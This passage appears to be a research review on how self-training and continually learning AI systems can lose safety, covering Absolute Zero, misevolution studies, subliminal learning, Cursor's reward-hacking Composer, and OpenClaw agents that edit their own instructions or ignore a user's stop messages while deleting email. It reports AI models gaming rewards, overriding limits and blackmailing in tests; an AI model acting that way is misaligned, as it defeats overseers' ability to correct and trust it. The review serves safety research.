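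Some behaviour is never judged because no one notices it. In the example from Baldassarre and colleagues, the user could forbid night visits only because the robot had already disturbed someone. If it had searched the drawers while everyone was out, the user might never have known there was anything to correct.

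## Experiments on language models that make their own training data

A language model can write, attempt and learn from thousands of exercises without anybody reading them. People control this kind of training mainly by setting its rules in advance and testing the model afterwards.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on programming exercises that the models had written themselves. A single model both proposes the tasks and solves them. Each task involves a short program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input, and there are three types:

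- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program.

Training starts from one example, a program that returns whatever it receives. In each round, the model receives some of its earlier tasks and writes different ones. A Python interpreter runs each new program to find the correct output. Filters remove programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The model then attempts the remaining tasks, the interpreter checks its answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model both to write tasks and to solve them.

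The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward *r* depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

*r* = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise

Zhao and colleagues wanted this rule to favour tasks of moderate difficulty. It gives no reward for trivial or impossible tasks, but among the others it rewards the hardest most. If the solver makes eight attempts at each task, the proposer receives 0.5 for a task solved four times and 0.875 for a task solved only once.

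In principle, the rule has the same weakness as a curiosity reward that keeps an agent watching television static. A program could scramble a number so thoroughly that the model can only guess the last digit of the result. The program gives the same output every time, so it passes the filters, and the model guesses correctly one time in ten. Over eight attempts, this task earns the proposer an average of 0.47, nearly as much as the 0.50 for a task that the model solves half the time and can learn from.

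The self-written exercises still made the models considerably more capable. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, however, human-selected problems worked slightly better, raising the score from 16.0 to 20.5, compared with 19.2 for self-written ones.

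Learning which tasks to propose accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write its own tasks but trained it only to solve them, and it improved about four-fifths as much as when they trained it to do both.

The paper also reports several worrying passages in the Llama model's written reasoning. In one, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The paper calls this an "uh-oh moment" and concludes that such systems still need oversight. A few examples, with no comparison to the original Llama model, cannot show that self-training caused this reasoning. But the interpreter checks only the answer, so it would not have penalised the reasoning.

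### Safety before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four Absolute Zero models and the Qwen models they came from on harmful requests from four benchmarks. HarmBench contains 400 requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench more than 21,000. Only the programming models were given the fourth, RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious software. Other AI models judged the answers. The table shows the share of safe answers before and after self-training. For RedCode-Gen, it shows the share of requests the models refused.

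| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 comparisons show a decline. The smallest, 2.7 points on 300 requests, could be due to chance. The declines of 5.7 to 9.4 points on SALAD-Bench are far too large to be due to chance, given the number of requests. The largest change was on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller programming model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one.

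Shao and colleagues ran the self-training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models and measured safety on HarmBench every 10 steps to see how the decline developed. Safety declined gradually, so a safety check at the start became less informative about the current model as training continued, as premise 5 of the conceptual argument predicts.

SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, trains on progressively harder tasks set by a component that looks at its recent failures. After training, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on 140 test cases involving risks such as phishing websites. Some of that increase may reflect greater skill, because its success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor also rose, from 13.0% to 40.5%. But it also intended unsafe actions more often in most categories, and it carried out harmful instructions that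 it had refused before training.

### Agents that learn from their own notes

An agent can also learn without changing its parameters, by keeping notes on past work and consulting them later. Shao and colleagues tested this with SE-Agent, a system for fixing software, running on the programming model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 problems over three rounds and condensed its experience into general strategies. Its solve rate rose from 46% to 60%.

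The researchers then gave the model the RedCode-Gen requests for malicious software, with its strategies included in the prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor fully complied. Programming advice written by people might have had the same effect, so a fair test would also include human-written advice of equal length.

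In another experiment, researchers gave seven models a new request along with records of past cases, including how satisfied the customers or patients were. For example, after seeing records in which refunds earned high ratings, an agent might issue a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. No model acted unsafely in these cases without the records. In one run of 40 cases with the records, OpenAI's GPT-5 acted unsafely 14 times and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 39 times. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the experiment shows how agents use a misleading memory, but not how often they would create one.

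In a related simulation, an agent built up its own records over 100 customer interactions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A test at round 50 would not have revealed the coming change.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a similar design for simulated household agents. The agents first gain experience on harmless chores and then receive harmful household instructions.

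An agent's safety can also change when a program reorganises how the agent works. Shao and colleagues used a search program to rearrange the steps by which a model answered coding questions, favouring arrangements that scored well. The winning arrangement produced three answers and picked one. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing about the arrangement looked dangerous. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which were often more harmful when the request was malicious.

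The researchers tried a simple remedy for each kind of change:

| What changed | Remedy | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench) | Training on 1,000 pairs of answers to prefer the safe one | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Notes (SE-Agent, RedCode-Gen) | Instruction to treat memories only as references | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Arrangement of steps (RedCode-Gen) | Instruction to avoid choosing unsafe answers | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

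Extra training recovered about 70% of the lost safety. The two instructions recovered only about a quarter of it, although the one about memories did not reduce the number of software problems solved. All three remedies needed people to notice the decline and decide what counted as safe.

### Whether choosing the data caused the decline

One objection to these results is that some of the models were not very safe to begin with. All four Absolute Zero models started as base models, which are trained to predict text but have had little training in refusing harmful requests. Before self-training, they answered about 30–36% of HarmBench requests unsafely.

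Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started instead with three smaller models that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained each one with Absolute Zero and with another self-training method, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. Refusal rates began at 96–99%, fell by 15–20 points in the first 200 steps, and levelled off at about 70–75% by step 500. Self-training can therefore weaken initially strong refusals. Because the rates levelled off, these runs do not show the runaway growth that feedback could produce in theory.

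A harder objection is that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when the training data are harmless, so the cause may be training on a narrow skill, whoever chooses the exercises. Shao and colleagues found some evidence for this when they collected the exercises that a model had solved correctly during self-play and fine-tuned the original model to imitate the solutions. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than after self-play, which left the rate at 63.5%. Self-play was therefore not necessary for the decline. But both models learned from exercises that a model had written, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of further training from the effect of letting the model choose the exercises.

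That would require the comparison described earlier, between identical models trained on self-chosen and human-chosen data. With equal amounts of the same kind of training:

effect of self-choice = safety with human-chosen data − safety with self-chosen data

Suppose a model's refusal rate falls from 98% to 73% after it trains on exercises it chose itself. If the rate falls to 75% with human-chosen exercises, letting the model choose accounts for only 2 of the 25 points lost. If it falls only to 95%, letting the model choose accounts for 22.

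None of the studies cited here makes this comparison for safety. Zhao and colleagues compared their models with others trained on human-selected problems, but only on coding and mathematics. Some of those models started from the same Qwen models, so testing them for refusals would be an easy first step, but the comparison would not be fair because the amount and method of training also differed.

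The closest comparison involves an AI system training another model rather than itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods and data to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not help. These results suggest that data chosen by an AI system need not make a model less safe if people have specified safety as the target and can measure it. Safety was not a target in Absolute Zero, which rewarded only correct answers and suitable difficulty.

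Even if human-chosen exercises caused the same decline, the people choosing them could add examples of refusals to the next batch. Shao and colleagues point out that this is harder when the system generates its own data.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

When Shao and colleagues examined the exercises from their self-play run, they found harmless coding tasks and nothing explicitly unsafe. However, reading the data cannot rule out every problem, because a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, which is called *subliminal learning*.

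Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes how they prompted one model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the same procedure with smaller models:

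1. Instruct a model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. Remove any answer that refers to cats.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction.
4. Ask the copy 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

According to the paper, the student acquires a steering vector from the numbers. A steering vector is a fixed shift in a model's internal activity that pushes its answers in one direction.

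The effect also occurs with ordinary language. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained a student model on paraphrases that had been closely checked for faithfulness to the original texts. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to the teacher's preference for dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. A filter based on meaning would therefore miss the trait, and someone using it might even mistake the contradictory texts for protection against it.

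According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student model may also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the original trait may miss them.

It is unclear how widely the effect applies. The evidence comes mainly from teachers and students that are copies of the same model, and results for different models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added parameters. Most of these experiments involved harmless preferences, although Cloud and colleagues reported that misalignment could also pass between models.

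People who screen model-written data should examine its source as well as the text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each item and testing that model for unwanted traits. The need for these checks weakens the earlier argument that people can inspect a dataset and remove the suspect part.

A system that trains on its own output meets the same-model condition. This may make little difference during normal training, because the system already shares the traits of the model it learns from. It could matter more when developers try to undo a mistake. Suppose a model develops an unwanted trait halfway through self-training, and its developers return to the original version, delete every suspicious exercise and retrain it on the rest. The remaining exercises could bring the trait back, so it would be safer to discard everything the affected versions wrote.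 This prediction is based on experiments with a single teacher and student, and researchers still need to test it in a self-training loop.

### What people can achieve by choosing the data

Model-written data can also improve alignment when people decide what the data should teach. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic had found in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average across the three kinds of test.

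The researchers compared several sets of training data, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text:

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| More data of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

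Training on good actions alone helped only a little. To get better reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions about honesty, uncertainty and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas while containing about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in the advice conversations never had to act.

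Claude wrote most of this material, but people chose the kind of situation, the steps for writing it and the standard for a good answer. That standard was Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. In the final step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer over Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

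Some improvements carried over to other situations. Training on dilemmas close to the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misalignment in broader audits. The advice data gave the best overall result on an older version of those audits. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

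The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks designed to discourage harm. Absolute Zero gives no reward for avoiding harm, so it would be a harder test of whether the benefits last. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training environments encouraged cheating.

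Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also saw training on similar dilemmas fail to generalise, and found better data by trying many versions. Their experiments used older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They show that carefully chosen data can have broad effects, but do not give a reliable way to predict which data will do so in a new model.

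Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This ability makes reading a model's reasoning a less useful safeguard. Zhao and colleagues noticed the worrying reasoning in their Llama model only because the model wrote it out.

### Protecting safety during self-training

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of refusals by protecting the parts of a model that produce them. They used a tool that breaks down the model's internal activity into separate features, and identified those that made refusals more likely across 1,429 harmful prompts. These came to less than 2% of all features. During self-training, the model then maximises:

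*J* − *λD*

Here *J* is the usual reward from self-training, *D* measures how far the protected features' activity has moved from the original, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The other features can change freely.

Under certain assumptions, if *D* is at most *ε*, the average probability of refusing a harmful request changes by at most *C*√*ε*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the model. Halving this limit requires reducing *ε* to a quarter of its value. If *C* is large, the guarantee is of little practical use. In experiments with three models and two self-training methods, Liu and colleagues report that the penalty preserved safety better than adding a reward for safe answers, with very little loss of capability.

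The protected features come from the original model and stay fixed throughout training. Keeping them fixed can preserve good refusals, but it would not teach the model to recognise kinds of harmful request that the original model missed.

Other researchers use self-play to look for such gaps. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) trains a model both to attack and to resist attacks in a single loop. It also stores attempts that earned low rewards and returns to them later, so the model keeps practising on its past weaknesses. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses three roles instead of two. In both, the model still generates much of its own training data, but people have made safety part of the reward. How well this works depends on whether the reward can detect harmful answers, and harm is much harder to check automatically than the output of a short program.

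## Observations of systems that keep learning or adapting in use

Systems in use deal with real customers and real inboxes, which experiments can only imitate, but researchers don't control the conditions. Ideal field evidence would show how a system behaved at release, what it took in afterwards, how its behaviour then changed, and how an identical copy behaved with learning turned off. None of the cases below includes all four.

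*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between types of change that a system can undergo after release: changes that last for one conversation, changes stored in files that the system reads again later, and changes to the model's weights (its learned parameters). An AI system can also influence the next model by writing or selecting its training data.

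It is still unusual for a leading model's weights to change during use, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

### Products retrained on users' reactions

In the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues simulated, the system's choices changed the data it learned from next. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a similar loop with real users. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether people accept its suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

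One new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers did the same amount of work with each version, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed:

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

The improvement therefore came mostly from leaving out suggestions that users did not want. This spares them interruptions, but the model gets no feedback on suggestions it doesn't show. If it wrongly stopped making some useful kind of suggestion, users' reactions would not correct the mistake unless it occasionally tried that kind again.

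Cursor uses the same approach for Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

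The company also compared versions by giving them to different users. With the retrained model, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The comparison is still stronger evidence than most field reports offer, but it measures only usefulness, and Jackson and colleagues publish no equivalent figures for safety.

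Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as the command for reading a file. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data and so avoided the penalty for them.

A small example shows how such a habit could spread even though training never rewards it. Suppose that on hard tasks the model makes a genuine attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. Each round of training penalises the failed attempts and halves their weight, but leaves the weight of broken calls alone. After one round, the share of broken calls is:

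2 / (2 + 49) ≈ 4%

It reaches 14% after three rounds and 40% after five, which would take about a day at Cursor's pace. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other exploit was harder to define. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model could not lose reward for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. Unlike Mentee's requests for help, Composer's questions were partly a way to avoid penalties for bad edits. Overseers therefore can't assume that a learning system is more deferential because it asks more questions.

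Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users who are trying to get work done will object, and each exploit becomes "a bug report". This is persuasive for faults that users notice, but the team found the excess of questions by monitoring the rate of editing, not through complaints, and a user might accept code with a subtle security flaw and never complain. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both cases it did not.

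A new version every five hours means up to 34 a week. If an outside laboratory spent two weeks evaluating one version, Cursor could have replaced it 67 times by the end. The company's tests before each release partly solve this problem, but only for the qualities they measure. They could miss a change that the Oxford initiative imagines, in which a coding model gradually refuses less. People who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so training the model to satisfy them might have this effect without anyone attacking it. Jackson and colleagues report no such change in Composer.

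They expect future agents to work for hours before a user returns. Each judgement would then cover a complete piece of work, but people would see less of how the agent did it.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer with full system access and uses a language model such as Claude or Gemini. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) explains that OpenClaw stores memories, a description of its identity and a library of skills in files that load at the start of every session. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files, so what the agent writes in one session becomes part of its instructions in the next.

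Sheth and colleagues cite a case in which an agent scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own SOUL.md, the file that describes how it should act, and nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks. Their only source is a post by CrewClaw about setting limits for OpenClaw agents. They do not identify the owner, quote the added instructions or describe any logs, so it is unclear how the agent's behaviour changed or whether the owner had asked for something similar. The incident is unconfirmed but plausible, since OpenClaw's design allows such an edit and some add-on "Self-Evolve" skills permit agents to change their instructions without asking.

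A similar story has even less support. Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month* describes a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which an agent called Hazel reported making 12 of the 14 changes to its files in 30 days. A language model can easily produce a false account of its past, and the article acknowledges that no outsider has validated Hazel's method.

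The deleted email case is much better documented. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, described it in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. She had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier material to make room in the model's working memory. Yue says the agent lost her original instruction during compaction, and it began deleting messages.

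Her screenshot shows four messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, starting with a question about what the agent was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to delete email. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue's posts and screenshot are good evidence that the agent deleted email and that her messages failed to stop it. The explanation of the cause is her own, though it fits how such agents work. The number of emails deleted is less certain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts it at "hundreds" in an AI-written summary, but the posts Willison quotes contain no number.

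This agent continued with its assigned task but lost the restriction, and nothing suggests that it had acquired a new goal. The incident is therefore better evidence about controllability than about drifting values. The test inbox could not have revealed the problem because it never filled the agent's memory, much as a maze with cheese only in the corner cannot show whether a mouse has learned to seek the cheese or the corner. A separate program that blocked every deletion until Yue confirmed it would have kept working after the agent lost her instruction.

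A test environment may be connected to outside systems even when people believe it is closed. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a misconfiguration had connected some of its cybersecurity tests to the internet, and that Claude models had broken into real outside systems.

Stored instructions should be easier to repair than weights. The Oxford initiative notes that people can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. But the repair may be incomplete if the agent has written other notes in the meantime. In a small pilot experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) found that restoring an agent's original self-description, after it had built up memories under an altered one, did not restore its original behaviour. Owners would need to restore all the files from a copy made before the change, and would lose anything useful the agent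 had recorded since.

Researchers can also watch such agents instead of waiting for owners to report accidents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts and lasting file storage, and let them run any command. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks on a live chat server. The study recorded ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour, so it avoids the bias of collecting only failures. However, some researchers impersonated owners and planted malicious instructions, so these counts do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

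### AI systems that help train their successors

AI systems already produce a good deal of training material for other models, such as the ethical advice that Claude wrote for Anthropic's researchers. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. To make some of these tasks, an agent takes a working program with a large set of tests and deletes particular features while keeping the rest functional. The model in training then has to rebuild the deleted features, and the tests are used to calculate its reward.

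People designed this recipe, but the agent has some influence over what the model practises because it decides what to delete. Cursor reports that creating tasks on this scale led to unexpected reward hacking as the model became more skilled. Although each task came from real code and had an automatic check, the recipe's designers had not foreseen every way of earning the reward.

Selecting existing text could have a less visible effect. Pope and two colleagues imagined a model that removes "factually implausible" text from its successor's training data. If the model is slightly prejudiced against some group, it may remove more of the favourable text about them. The successor then learns a stronger prejudice and applies it when filtering the next dataset. This is the same feedback as in the worked example of flawed exercises, except that it runs from one model to the next. To detect it, a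 laboratory would have to compare what successive models keep and discard from the same text.

Laboratories' publications about AI's role mainly report how much work it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025, and that agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. It says that AI is not yet capable of full recursive self-improvement, which it defines as designing and developing its own successor without people. As with self-written exercises, the amount of code does not show how much choice people have handed over to AI.

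Many people inside these companies nevertheless think they could be close to automating the research as well. According to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about this in July 2026. IFP summarises their claim as saying that the companies "are close" to full automation, but the wording in the statement Clark reproduces is "could be close". The signatories can see unpublished work, so their opinion carries some weight, but it is a forecast, not a measurement of how much AI systems decide today.

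In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's waiting period could grow over time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

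The wait gives people time to look for unwanted traits before a model can pass them on. It helps only if their tests can find those traits within two weeks, and the commitment as worded does not require the model to pass a test. Earlier models can continue the same research during the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait completely inadequate. He supposes that rapid self-improvement might reach a dangerous level after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days for six waits of 60 to 90 days. Even the longer delay would help only if people used the time well.

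### Gaps in the record

Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether a system changed because of what it learned. Live in the Future describes a report in the magazine CIO about an agent that helped a lender assess credit applications. At first the agent reliably checked applicants' income, but it later skipped the check in 20–30% of cases. In the meantime, people had adjusted its prompts, added a tool and upgraded its model, so the drift may not have come from anything the agent chose. To find out, the lender would have had to keep one copy unchanged and run both on the same applications.

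The number of known incidents is also weak evidence of how common they are. OpenClaw reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. If one user in 1,000 had lost email as Yue did, there would have been about 300 cases, and if one in 100,000 had, there would have been three. Either rate could produce a single famous case, because most people do not publish their screenshots. Company reports leave out cases for a different reason. Cursor described exploits that it had already found and fixed, and its report could not include exploits that nobody had noticed.

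Few systems in use have much freedom over what they learn from. Programmers give Composer its tasks, Cursor writes the reward, and an OpenClaw agent mostly does what its owner asks. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed and treat these cases as precursors. The record cannot show how a learner would behave if it chose most of its own inputs for months, and a lack of serious accidents among more limited systems is only weak evidence that such a learner would be safe.

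Pacchiardi and colleagues propose gathering better evidence before a system is released. Evaluators would put copies of the system through long, controlled series of interactions, including some in which it chooses its next input. They would pause its learning at intervals to test how its abilities and tendencies had changed, then use the results to train monitors that forecast how a system in use is likely to develop.

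Small differences in experience may make such forecasts unreliable, and copies that start out alike may settle into different lasting patterns of behaviour. If 5% of copies eventually develop a harmful pattern, a trial of 20 copies has about a 36% chance of missing it. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also want monitoring to continue after release, much as health authorities track the side effects of medicines.

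## How researchers weigh autonomy against control

Nobody can yet guarantee that a learner which chooses its own training inputs will stay aligned, so researchers have to decide how much freedom to allow it. Some would build more autonomous learners now and develop safeguards alongside them. Others want to deal with the main risks before anyone deploys such a system. A few think complete alignment is unattainable and ask which failures society could tolerate.

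### Pursuing autonomy with controls

Dupoux and colleagues want researchers to pursue autonomous learning, partly because a system that cannot learn has safety problems of its own. For example, a robot with frozen parameters might keep stacking plates on a shelf that has come loose.

Some researchers would rely on carefully designed fitness rewards and training environments. They add that people may need to audit the meta-controller and be able to intervene in it or constrain it. For example, engineers auditing a household robot might find a rule that directs its attention to anything surprising, and add an exception for visitors' belongings.

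An audit like this would reveal the rule but not what it will lead the robot to do, because what surprises the robot depends on what it has learned. The other two controls can also fail, as Krueger and colleagues found with an outer loop and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found with restricted mazes.

Dupoux and colleagues also propose tests for autonomous learners. These measure how quickly and flexibly an agent learns, for example by counting the attempts it needs to master a new video game, but not whether it still pursues what people intended. Developers could add that check periodically during each simulated lifetime.

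### How much time there is

Dupoux and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that fully autonomous learners are probably decades away, which would give researchers a long time to develop safeguards. Many people in the industry think progress could be faster, including the employees who signed July's statement about automating AI research.

Investors are also backing systems that learn for themselves. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest ever seed investment (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Its founder, David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, hopes to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, is supporting the company's plan to build systems that learn continuously and discover new knowledge for themselves.

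Funding reflects investors' hopes rather than researchers' achievements. A better reason to doubt the estimate is that AI now does some of the research. According to Kahn, one of Silver's new colleagues, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. If AI made research five times as fast, a fully autonomous learner that needed 20 more years of work at the old pace would need four.

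The gain would be smaller if the main obstacle were the computation needed to simulate so many lifetimes rather than human effort. But given the pace of AI progress in 2026, it would be unwise to plan on having decades. Less autonomous systems also cause problems sooner. For example, Cursor found that its coding model had learned to exploit its reward.

### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues want companies and researchers to address the risks of open-ended systems before deploying them. Their main reason is that safety checks on such systems can go out of date. They call on funders to support safety research, on governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, and on companies to assess catastrophic risks together with outside experts.

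As one safeguard, they suggest a complexity budget, which limits how much each new output can differ from the last. This would help overseers keep up, but designers would also need to limit the total change. If complexity grew by 1% per output, it would double after 70 outputs.

They also suggest AI overseers that evolve alongside the system they supervise. But in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that using AI to help supervise AI is unlikely to be very useful for the next kind of AI system, in which he expects reinforcement learning to play a larger part.

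According to Sheth and colleagues, speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They do not prove this, and it can hold only for systems that already make the best possible use of their resources, because a badly designed learner could improve on all three. Hussonnois and colleagues, for example, made an agent much safer with almost no loss of usefulness.

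Putting safety first is difficult in practice because some faults appear only in use, as with Summer Yue's email assistant. Sheth and colleagues partly allow for this by matching the limits to the stakes, so that a system for art or games could explore more freely than one for medicine. They are less clear about how much delay they want. They call for action "before further development" but tell critics that they do not want to constrain development broadly, and they set no standard for when a system is safe enough to deploy.

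In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue for continuing because a superhuman system must do things no person can and therefore can't learn them all from a fixed stock of human data. It must create and test its own explanations and learn which data to learn from. They also believe research on open-ended systems will be essential for deploying any increasingly autonomous AI safely.

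Some researchers want people to guide open-ended systems towards knowledge that humans can understand and use. Under their definition, which Sheth and colleagues adopted, a system is open-ended only for an observer who can learn from its output. Someone reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones and be unable to understand the new ones, while an AI system with a larger memory could continue. Developers could base a stopping rule on this definition and pause a system when studying it no longer helps qualified people predict it.

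Open-endedness also comes in degrees. AdA, an agent that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, stopped showing much new behaviour after about a month of training, because its tasks and its neural network were too limited. Designers can therefore build systems that are open-ended only for a limited time.

Even if superhuman AI requires open-endedness, that doesn't settle when to build it. If nobody can yet make an open-ended system safe, then nobody can yet make superhuman AI safe either, which is a reason to wait.

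### Learning from experience

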